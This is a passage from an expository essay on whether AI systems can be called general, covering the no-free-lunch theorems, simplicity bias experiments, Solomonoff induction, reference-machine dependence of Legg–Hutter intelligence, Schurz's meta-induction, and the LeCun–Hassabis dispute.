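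The limit on size matters because a large enough network can store the labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which standard image networks learned random labels almost perfectly but failed on new images, since the labels followed no pattern that could carry over to them.

Unlike Wolpert's average, this theorem covers almost every random data set individually. But it doesn't prove that a learner will succeed whenever the labels have a short program. A good encryption scheme can be a short program, yet labels produced with it look random to anyone without the key. Goldblum and colleagues add that transformers, the type of network behind most chat assistants, do a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from running many simple algorithms. Low complexity makes learning possible in principle,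 but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular learner succeeds.

### Experiments with labels, tables and sequences

Goldblum and colleagues ran several such experiments. The results date from 2023–24 and the models are now old, so the design of the experiments is more informative today than the exact scores.

They began by compressing the labels of a range of tabular data sets (tables in which each row is a case and each column a feature). They trained a small network and used its predictions to encode the labels. The total size included the encoded labels, the compressed network and about 2.5 kilobytes of code. They had balanced the classes beforehand, so that always predicting the most common label wouldn't shorten the encoding. For most of the tables, the total was well below the size of a plain list of labels. The same was true of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections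 of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

A more surprising test used convolutional networks, which engineers designed to detect the same local patterns anywhere in an image. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of a table into an image, with one pixel per feature, and trained a small convolutional network on tasks such as predicting flight delays. The network performed well, even though neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other and its bias toward local patterns should have been useless or harmful.

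To find out why, they calculated a guarantee based on compressed size. If a network compresses to K bits and has n training cases, its error on new cases is above its training error by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A network of 1,000 bits with 100,000 training cases, for example, has a gap of at most 5.9 percentage points with 99% probability. The guarantees for the tables came close to the errors that the researchers measured, so simplicity alone could account for most of the networks' success. The researchers had trained these networks in a restricted way that made them easy to compress, however. The experiment is good evidence that simple rules work for these tables, but weaker evidence that ordinary training finds rules that simple.

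They also tested whether language models give higher probability to simpler sequences. They built formulas from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. As complexity rose, the probability given by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, fell roughly exponentially. The largest version gave simple sequences a higher probability than the smallest did.

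GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of human text, so it could have learned this preference from that text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters and no training. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits from each source and counted a sequence as simple if it repeated a short block.

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
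| Uniform distribution | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained models did prefer simpler sequences, and with this many samples the difference is not due to chance. But the difference is only 0.36, while training lowered the figure by between 37 and 52. By this measure, nearly all of the preference came from training on human text. The preference is therefore weaker evidence of a bias that suits any task, since a preference learned from human text might only suit tasks that resemble that text.

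But even a slight built-in preference can change a learner's predictions. Under the uniform distribution, a run of 100 ones has a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰. Suppose a learner gives that run a probability of one in a million and treats other sequences about equally. After 99 ones, the learner will be almost certain that the next digit is also a one. An average over all sequences can hide such a preference.

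Goldblum and colleagues also address the common argument, based on the no-free-lunch theorems, that an expert has to pick the right model for each problem. They imagine testing 100 million models on 20,000 held-out cases and keeping the best. They calculate that, with a probability above 99%, its error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out cases. (Their formula gives a tighter limit of 2.4.) The limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so testing many more models loosens it only slightly. Like the bound for empirical risk minimisation, it holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and it doesn't guarantee that any of the 100 million models is good.

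They also combined two image networks into one system that gives priority to the smaller network wherever it fits the data. GoogLeNet, the smaller network, performed better on the small photographs, and ViT performed better on ImageNet, a much bigger collection.

| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

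The combination nearly has the strengths of both, which supports the view that one system can replace several. But it is three points worse than GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100, so it isn't more general in the sense that doesn't depend on how tasks are weighted. GoogLeNet would still rank first under a task distribution with nearly all its weight on CIFAR-100.

Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and acknowledge that the pattern may not hold for all data sets and models. No theorem could prove that it does, because which data sets people will encounter is an empirical question.

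### Where a preference for simplicity falls short

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later tested the limits of this view in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the bias of small networks and measuring whether they improved. To do this, they changed the activation functions, the small formulas that a network's units apply to their inputs. The usual choice, ReLU, makes a network favour simple functions. For each of more than 20 data sets, they had a program search for an activation function that gave better results on new cases.

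For image classification, the search gained very little. When it started from ReLU, it ended with a function close to a smooth variant that engineers already use. The researchers then kept the same images but had the networks predict the digit as a number on a scale instead of as one of ten classes. On this task the new activation functions were clearly better, because they helped the networks learn more complex functions. Changing only the form of the answer was enough to change which bias worked best.

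On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Networks with adjusted activation functions did as well as the trees. The best level of complexity was low for some data sets and higher for others.

These results are compatible with those of Goldblum and colleagues, who showed that a network built for images can do well on tables, but not that it matches a method suited to tables. The two groups also measured complexity differently. Teney and colleagues measured how much a network's output goes up and down between data points. If sales jump every Saturday, the rule for predicting them has a very short program but a jagged graph. Real tasks could therefore have short programs even where a network's bias toward smooth functions is a handicap. The results do count against the idea that the simplicity bias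 of today's networks suits every ordinary task.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. In the classical theory, the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation depends on how many rules are on the list or, for infinite lists, on how flexible the list is as a whole. A list of a thousand extremely complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a list of a thousand simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule to its success on new cases. They argue that calling a preference for simple rules "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

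The guarantee based on compressed size holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, so it is not the missing theorem. You could give the shortest codes to the most convoluted rules, and the formula would still be valid, but it would be useless unless those rules happened to fit the data. As Ebtekar and colleagues also note, any weighting of possibilities amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. The guarantees for the tables were informative because short programs in an ordinary programming language fit the data, which is a fact about the tables that does not follow from the theorem.

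One could explain the success of neural networks by supposing that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt this as a general claim, and add that if we infer the world's simplicity from the networks' success, we can't then use it to explain that success. Alternatively, people may introduce some of the simplicity when they collect, sort and standardise data. This matters to an assessor because a tidy benchmark may then have more structure than the cases a system will handle in use. A more cautious option is to look for structure one domain at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue that natural images have particular statistical patterns and that networks succeed on images because they are good at finding those patterns. That could well be right, but it gives little reason to expect success with tabular data.

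### A general model doing a specialist's work

If tasks share structure, one model should be able to do work that used to need specialist systems. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how general-purpose GPT-6 models design protein shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing code.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to make. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the figures come from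 separate studies. Each target had at least one success, but oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results, lists 18 for one target and only one for another.

A second experiment used existing antibodies and nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins. The models generated 182 new sequences for the parts of six nanobodies that attach to the target, and 128 (70%) attached. Of 272 redesigned antibody fragments, 179 (66%) could still attach.

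The models' results on computer benchmarks depended heavily on the task. On MotifBench, which tests whether a system can build a protein around a required fragment, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93%, compared with 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. But oaoage reports that the models were weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence and may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

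The protein predictor from the earlier examples is good at predicting whole structures. A general model can now do much protein work as well as write letters and code, but the specialist is still better at its own task. An assessor therefore can't rank the two without weighting the tasks. The assessor also has to decide whether to score a model alone or together with the models that help it, because GPT-6.2 got the 10.9% result with help from specialised models and might have done worse alone.

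The example shows that one model can be broad, but not that shared structure is the reason. A model that learned biology, law and programming as largely separate skills could produce the same results as one that used something common to all three. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether training on unrelated subjects improves a model's protein designs. The difference may not matter much for classifying a system, unless the assessor wants to predict how it will do on an untested task.

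### What shared structure leaves open

Shared structure would completely settle whether a system is general if the system did very well on every task that anyone wanted to include. Its generality score would then be high under any weighting of those tasks.

Actual systems do better on some tasks than others, so how general they seem still depends on how much weight each task gets. A model might be good at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins and poor at predicting whole protein structures. Both tasks have plenty of structure, since computers can learn both, but that gives no reason to weight one more than the other.

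The evidence on complexity excludes the enormous number of tasks that have random labels, but nobody would use those to judge whether a system is general. People who disagree about a system's generality disagree about tasks involving letters, proteins, chess and robot control, and the evidence excludes none of these.

Someone could weight tasks by their complexity, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, as a universal prior does. This would be a new proposal, and the experiments don't support it. Adding two numbers takes a far shorter program than translating a contract, but few people would say addition should count for more in judging whether a system is general.

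Knowing how often each task comes up would not be enough either. A control system for a power station might spend almost all its time on routine adjustments and face an emergency once in ten years. Weighting tasks by frequency would make the emergency count for almost nothing, although for many purposes it is the most important task.

### The circularity objection

All the evidence that real-world tasks share structure comes from tasks people have already tried. Using it to predict success on new tasks assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones, which is the circularity in the second half of Hume's dilemma. Collecting more data sets doesn't remove the circularity. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch argument applies equally to a learner that uses earlier tasks to choose its bias.

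Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw their answer from philosophers who deny that induction needs one general principle. Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume had made a logical slip. Every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but that doesn't mean they all need the same one. A biologist who predicts a protein's shape assumes that similar sequences tend to fold in similar ways, while an engineer who filters spam assumes that senders reuse their wording. If senders change their tactics, the engineer's assumption fails but the biologist's is unaffected.

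On this view, researchers need to defend only assumptions about their own problem, not the claim that the world as a whole is suited to learning. A biologist, for example, defends an assumption about protein folding with evidence from chemistry and known structures, and can then use the guarantees that hold under that assumption.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this replaces the circle with a regress, since the evidence from chemistry rests on further assumptions, and those rest on others. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than relying on one enormous assumption that nobody can test, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter. They conclude that the chain soon leads to beliefs that people didn't get from machine learning. That leaves the old problem of induction, which affects all of science equally and which the no-free-lunch theorems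 do not make any worse.

The local answer is easier to apply to a specialist system than to a general one. An assessor of the protein predictor can examine one assumption about folding, but an assessor of a chat assistant needs either a separate assumption for each kind of work or a general claim about simplicity, which Sterkenburg and colleagues find unsupported. The assistant's good record with letters and code is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on proteins. If proteins have much weight in the task distribution, the assessor should test the assistant on them.

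## Whether the right task distribution can be learned or derived

Instead of choosing the task weights, an assessor could try to learn them from experience, using a record of the tasks that people have needed done, or derive them from a general principle, such as a preference for simple possibilities. Researchers have studied both approaches mainly as ways of choosing a learner's inductive bias. Their results are useful for that, but they help much less with deciding which tasks should count towards a generality score.

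### Learning the weights from past tasks

In the earlier example, an unknown rule on the numbers 0 to 18 turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The other 16 values are still open, so 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit these observations. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, exactly 19¹⁵ of those rules map 0 to any given number. A learner that treats all rules as equally likely therefore gives each of the 19 possible answers for 0 a probability of 1/19, both before and after the three observations.

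The natural reply is that we have met many unknown rules before, and simple ones have turned out to be right more often than odd cubics. Ebtekar and colleagues answer with a *meta-no-free-lunch* result, which treats a whole series of tasks as one larger task. Suppose a series has N tasks, each a function that assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs. After a learner has seen m of these functions in full, k^((N−m)n) series are still possible. Any given function comes next in k^((N−m−1)n) of them, so the functions already seen give no reason to prefer any of the kⁿ candidates for the next task. The proof gives every possible function a number, which makes guessing the next task the same problem as guessing an unseen value of a single function.

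For example, suppose each task is to label two kinds of bowl as tasty or not. There are four possible tasks and 64 possible series of three. If both kinds are tasty in the first two tasks, four series remain, one for each possible third task.

Evolution doesn't solve the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for the 19 numbers. Each day they are all tested on one number, and only those whose rule returns it unchanged survive. If the original population contained all rules in equal proportions, then after tests on 4, 8 and 11, only 1 in 19 survivors will pass a test on a new number, the same share as on the first day.

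Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, had already applied this reasoning to methods that learn from experience which learning algorithm to use, of which cross-validation is the standard example. He shows that under some weightings of tasks, cross-validation does worse than random guessing and anti-cross-validation does better.

Cross-validation can pick the worse learner. Suppose a deck has five red and five black cards, and you have seen four red and two black. One learner predicts that every unseen card has the more common colour among the seen cards, and another predicts the less common colour. You hide each seen card in turn and have both learners guess it from the other five. The first learner gets four of the six right and the second gets two, so cross-validation picks the first. But that learner predicts red for all four unseen cards,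 and only one of them is red.

An assessor with a year of requests to a chat assistant can still use them to forecast next month's. The forecast assumes that people's needs change slowly, and the assessor can defend that assumption with local evidence, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend. The meta-no-free-lunch result rules out defending it from the past requests alone. The assumption is weakest for a new general system, because people will probably start using it for jobs that nobody gave to a computer before. Even a perfect forecast would cover only how often each task comes up, not how much it matters.

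### Weighting possibilities by program length

If learning from experience requires a starting assumption, perhaps logic can supply one. The best-known proposal is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin later made mathematically rigorous. It predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and one can translate many other prediction problems into that form. The method has four steps.

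1. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and consider every program that prints 0s and 1s.
2. Give a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. As the data arrive, drop every program whose output disagrees with them.
4. Predict the next digit by a vote of the remaining programs, according to their weights.

In symbols, the total weight behind a string x is

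M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum covers the programs p whose output starts with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes M(x) as the probability that the computer's output starts with x when fair coin flips supply its program.

Suppose there are only three programs. The first has 3 bits and prints 1s forever. The second has 5 bits and alternates between 1 and 0. The third has 10 bits and prints four 1s followed by 0s forever. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. If the data begin 1111, only the first and third programs still fit. The first has 128 times the weight of the third, so the method gives another 1 a probability of 128/129, or about 99%. The full list also includes programs that use random numbers, so the method can learn that a coin lands heads 70% of the time.

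Much of the appeal of universal induction is that it keeps every explanation that fits the evidence while favouring the simpler ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this respects both Occam's razor and the advice of Epicurus, who warned against discarding any such explanation.

The method also has a strong guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out using *log loss*, the same penalty as in cross-entropy but counted in bits. Giving a probability of q to what actually happens costs log₂(1/q) bits, so a 50% prediction costs one. Suppose that a rival predictor has weight w in the vote. On any sequence at all,

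total loss of the weighted vote − total loss of the rival ≤ log₂(1/w).

This holds because the probability that the vote gives to a sequence is a sum that includes w times the rival's probability. A rival with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can therefore beat the vote by at most 100 bits, whether they predict a thousand digits or a billion. The guarantee covers every computable predictor, since each has some weight. But it is only relative, and the vote also does badly on a sequence that no program predicts well.

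A guarantee of this kind does not require a preference for short programs, since any weights will give one as long as every program gets some weight. Sterkenburg argues that the method succeeds on computable sequences because it includes every computable possibility, and doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to this explanation. In 2020, Daniel Herrmann made a related criticism of a theorem in learning theory that people cite in support of the razor. Herrmann proved a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would support a preference for complex hypotheses.

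No real system can match Solomonoff's guarantee, for a reason that the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build an infinite sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit, yet the sequence is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no program can calculate its predictions exactly. A computer can approximate them with longer and longer calculations, but Sterkenburg points out that a later approximation may be less accurate than an earlier one.

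An assessor should therefore be wary of the argument that a system must be general because it approximates universal induction. Sterkenburg notes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation if one picks a suitable universal computer and suitable limits on the calculation, so even a learner that always predicts "tasty" would count.

### How much a universal prior helps

Later work has examined both classification and search under a universal prior. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argued that a bias towards short programs can succeed in every domain of interest. They described a classification method inspired by Solomonoff's work that, under some further assumptions, does well on problems with compressible structure.

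For search, Streeter had shown that methods don't all perform equally well under a universal prior, but not how much their performance differs. Tom Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter proved upper and lower limits on this difference in 2014. A rough calculation shows why it can be disappointingly small.

Suppose there are about a billion candidates (2³⁰) and only one is good. Specifying which one takes 30 bits, and suppose the rest of the program takes 20. Each such function then has a weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰, and all 2³⁰ of them together have a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. Every search method needs about half a billion attempts, on average, to find the good candidate in these functions. They therefore add about 512 attempts to every method's overall average, however well it does on everything else. With twice as many candidates, they add about 1,024.

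A universal prior can thus make the average search much shorter, but the average still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. This is partly because rare, very long searches can raise an average substantially. A method could quickly find the best candidate on problems that together have nearly all of the prior probability, and still have a poor average because of very long searches on one-in-a-million problems.

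### Why the choice of computer matters

The most important objection to a universal prior is that program length depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer or language used to measure it. A program for predicting protein structures might take a few bits in a language with a built-in command for that task, but millions in a language without one.

The usual reply is that the choice of universal computer makes only a constant difference. Any universal computer can run another's programs with an interpreter. If the interpreter takes c bits, switching computers lengthens programs by at most c bits and reduces their weights by at most a factor of 2^c.

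This is a good reply for long-run prediction. Switching adds at most c bits to the total loss, so an interpreter of 10,000 bits adds at most 0.01 bits per digit over a million digits, and less over longer sequences. The data also correct a bad starting point, because programs that predict badly lose weight.

The reply is much weaker for a short sequence. Over 100 digits, a bound of 10,000 bits is useless, since someone who always says "50%" loses only 100 bits. Sterkenburg adds that the order of the choices matters. If you fix two computers and let the sequence grow, the complexities they assign per digit will converge. But if you fix the sequence first, you can find two computers that disagree about its complexity by any amount.

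In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth turned this into a dilemma, which Sterkenburg summarises. A defender of Solomonoff induction might answer the objection about computability by using an approximation that a computer can run. But two such approximations need not converge, so the defender can't also answer the objection about reference machines by saying that the predictions converge in the long run. In a 2014 paper on unsolved problems in Solomonoff induction, Simon McGregor had asked what makes a description natural.

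A generality score is even more sensitive to the choice of reference machine than a short prediction is, because running more tests never corrects strange task weights.

Requiring a universal prior does almost nothing to narrow the range of possible scores. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the fact that mixing a universal prior with any other computable weighting produces another universal prior, even if the original prior keeps only 0.1% of the total weight. For example, each of the two weightings that gave the protein system generality scores of 48 and 86.4 can be given 99.9% of the weight in its own mixture, with the rest spread over all computable tasks by a universal prior. Both mixtures are universal priors, yet the system still scores about 48 under one and about 86 under the other.

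Even if nobody would use such a contrived prior, ordinary differences between languages are large enough to cause problems. An interpreter of only 10 bits allows a task's weight to differ by a factor of 1,024, and interpreters for real programming languages are far longer.

### A measure of intelligence that depends on the computer

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known score of this kind in 2007. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is a system that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. For an agent π, the score is

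Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where the sum covers every computable environment ν. V(π, ν) is the reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is the environment's weight under a universal prior. In the terms used here, Legg–Hutter intelligence is a generality score whose task distribution is a universal prior.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff induction from predictions to actions, gets the highest possible score, but only if the score uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter prove that under another universal prior, AIXI's score can be as close to 0 as you like, while some other agent's is close to 1. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

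The proof constructs an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and a reward of 1 forever if it is any other. This environment gets a weight of 0.999, and all computable environments share the remaining 0.001 according to an ordinary universal prior. The result is still a universal prior. Under this prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

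Leike and Hutter also show that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score under some universal prior. The prior that achieves this, which they call "dogmatic", puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from that policy.

An AIXI that starts with a dogmatic prior may never discover its mistake. While it follows the policy, the threatening environment looks exactly like a normal one, so its observations never count against the threat. It would have to deviate from the policy to find out, and it will do that only if it expects almost no reward from following it. In one example, AIXI predicts only a third of the digits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem, because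 it sees the next digit whatever it predicts.

Comparing agents without weighting the environments doesn't work here either. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that leads both to the first point where they differ, then rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes the other's. This environment is computable and easy to describe, so excluding tasks without computable structure doesn't solve the problem.

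It would help if one reference machine were more natural than the others. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find an objective weighting of universal computers. He imagined moving at random between them, with a higher chance of moving to one that is easy to simulate. A stable pattern in this process could have served as the weighting, but none exists.

Another idea is to require that the chosen computer and some standard computer can simulate each other with short interpreters. The standard computer must still be chosen, and the requirement may not exclude dogmatic priors. According to Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic computer can simulate the standard one with an interpreter of as few as 10 bits. The interpreter in the other direction is also short if the favoured policy is simple, such as "do nothing".

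Some results about agents don't depend on the prior in this way. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves one for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. In the long run, the agent's performance approaches that of the best policy. This is a good reason to build agents that explore, but an assessor can't use a long-run guarantee to rank two systems after a few weeks of testing.

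### Starting from what an observer already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, accept that simplicity depends on the language. They therefore ask how accessible something is to a particular observer, rather than looking for an absolute measure. The length of the shortest description depends on what the reader already has. In their example, you could specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing out the whole play, sending a compressed file or giving a command that downloads it, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy.

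An observer's *information vantage point* is all the information available to the observer, represented as a long string q that programs can consult. For someone with an internet connection, q might include a snapshot of the web. M^q is Solomonoff's weighting for a computer with access to q. If the observer has other programming languages, q contains their interpreters, and a program can use one by pointing to it, so the choice of underlying computer matters much less.

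Their main theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor P whose program is p. On any data x,

L(M^q, x) − L(P, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

L is the total log loss, and c is a constant that depends only on the underlying computer. MI^q(p : x) is the amount of information about x that p contains and q lacks. They define it as

MI^q(p : x) = log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)),

which measures how much more probable x becomes when a program can consult p as well as q. In words, a rival can beat M^q by a wide margin only if its program already contains information about the data that the observer doesn't have.

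Suppose the data are the answers to 500 yes-or-no questions that look random to the observer. A rival with the answer key in its code has up to about 500 bits of extra information and could win by about that much. A rival with a billion random digits in its code has a much longer program but no useful information about the answers, so it can't have a large advantage under the theorem. A second theorem shows that a short program can't reliably create useful information about the answers. An engineer who lacks the answers therefore can't expect to invent a predictor that does much better than M^q.

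This answers the meta-no-free-lunch result better than an appeal to past success does, because it doesn't assume that the world is simple or that the future will resemble the past. M^q may predict terribly, but nobody with the same information could have expected to do much better. It is a persuasive theory of which predictor to use given unlimited computing power.

M^q is no more computable than Solomonoff's original method, so Sterkenburg's doubts about approximations still apply. The theorem also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if one counts mistakes instead. Putnam's construction then produces a sequence on which M^q gets every digit wrong, although at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would get at least half of them right. They consider such sequences unnatural and hope to find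 a more general bound.

They also suggest that today's AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, but call the evidence preliminary. In some of the experiments they cite, networks trained on data from randomly generated programs did well on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, by the no-free-lunch argument, the training data can't fully explain this. They recommend studying what bias a network has before training, as Goldblum and colleagues did with GPT-2.

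For an assessor, the larger gap is that the theorem doesn't weight tasks by how much they matter. It holds for every x, whether x records protein structures or the order of cars in a car park. It can support the claim that a system learns about as well as anyone could from the available information, but whether the system is general also depends on the tasks.

Someone could use M^q itself as the task distribution, but the score would then depend on what q contains. If q includes the web, a published benchmark is easy to specify and gets a relatively high weight, while a task that nobody has written down gets very little. The score would then lean towards the tasks whose answers a system is most likely to have memorised. A developer also has private data and internal test results that a regulator lacks, so the two could give the same system different scores.

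The theorem suggests that if a system does far better on a test than seems possible with the information it was supposed to have, its code or parameters probably contain information about the test. No one can calculate MI^q exactly, but an assessor can check for leaked answers and write new test questions.

### Learning which method to trust

Ebtekar and colleagues took the idea of accessibility from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose own solution needs neither a universal prior nor an incomputable predictor. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) starts with a limited pool of methods whose predictions and track records are available. *Meta-induction* averages their predictions, giving more weight to methods that have done well so far.

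Suppose there are m methods in the pool, and each prediction gets a score between 0 and 1. After n rounds, the average score of Schurz's preferred version is below that of the best method in the pool by at most

1.77 √(ln m / n).

With ten methods, the gap is at most 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 2.7 points after 10,000. These limits hold for every possible sequence of events, even if some methods are designed to mislead the meta-inductivist. Copying whichever method has the best record is less safe, because a deceptive method can predict well until someone copies it and then fail. The basic result requires that the meta-inductivist can predict an average, such as 0.7. For yes-or-no predictions, Schurz uses either random choices or a group of predictors whose answers approximate the average.

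Schurz uses the result to answer Hume. He argues that mathematics justifies meta-induction without any assumption about the future. If ordinary scientific methods have the best track record so far, meta-induction then justifies continuing to rely on them. If clairvoyants had a better record, meta-induction would favour them instead.

Wolpert objects that meta-induction still ties with every other method when one averages over all possible sequences. Its advantage appears only in head-to-head comparisons, like the earlier one between methods A and B. He argues that, under standard decision theory, such an advantage is no reason to prefer a method if the averages are equal. He also says that Schurz favours a prior that treats all frequencies of 1s as equally likely, and Wolpert thinks this prior conflicts with much of statistical physics. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the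 no free lunch theorem*, replies that this is wrong because meta-induction isn't tied to any particular prior.

Both sets of theorems are correct, and they don't conflict. Someone who believed that all sequences were equally likely would have no reason to use meta-induction. But most people choosing between forecasting methods probably have no settled view about the sequence and want to avoid doing much worse than an available alternative, which gives them a good reason to use it.

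Meta-induction could help a hospital or laboratory decide which of several AI systems to rely on as results come in. An assessor would still have to choose how much weight to give each kind of task, because the systems' track records already depend on how often each kind came up. If most of a laboratory's jobs are predicting protein structures, the protein predictor will have the best record, and if most are writing letters, a letter-writing system will. Schurz's theorem guarantees a result close to that of the best single method on whatever mixture of jobs arrives, but the people who send in the work determine that mixture.

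## Judging the argument that general intelligence is impossible

Some researchers conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems that general intelligence can't exist. If they are right, no assessor could correctly call a system general, and a developer could describe a chat assistant as a specialist in an unusually large number of tasks. Whether they are right depends on what "general" means, and the best-known recent dispute mixes several meanings of the word.

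### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025) that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, where playing well means searching a large tree of possible moves. People don't have the memory for this, so computers beat them easily.

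Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and foundation models (the large models behind chat assistants, which people adapt to many uses) as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can do any calculation that any computer can. As for chess, he was more impressed that people had invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

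LeCun replied that real brains have limited resources. Suppose a brain receives a million signals, each either on or off, and has to answer yes or no. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for choosing the answer, and a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of them.

He and three co-authors then developed the position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a flawed goal and propose another.

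### Three meanings of "general"

Someone who calls a system general could be claiming that it is:

- the best at every possible task;
- able to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data; or
- competent across the range of tasks that people do.

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a system that is the best at every possible task. Where the conditions for a tie hold, all systems have the same average performance. The version without weights shows that every learner fails on some task that another learner can master. But Hassabis wasn't claiming that any system is exempt from these limits.

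The theorems about averages compare learners that all have the same limited data, and they ignore computing time, so they don't address whether a system with unlimited resources could learn any computable task. Putnam's separate argument does count against the claim that such a system could, at least if the claim is taken literally.

The theorems don't rule out a system that is competent across human tasks. These tasks are a tiny and very unrepresentative part of all possible tasks, and systems with the same average performance over the whole set can differ enormously on this part. Competence is also a lower standard than being the best, since a system could do every job in an office well even if each job had a specialist who could do it better.

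The chess example shows how easily the meanings get confused. Goldfeder and colleagues write that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is "not objectively good at chess", because ordinary computers play much better. That is a reason to deny that people are the best at chess, but not that they can learn it, since Carlsen did.

### Counting functions

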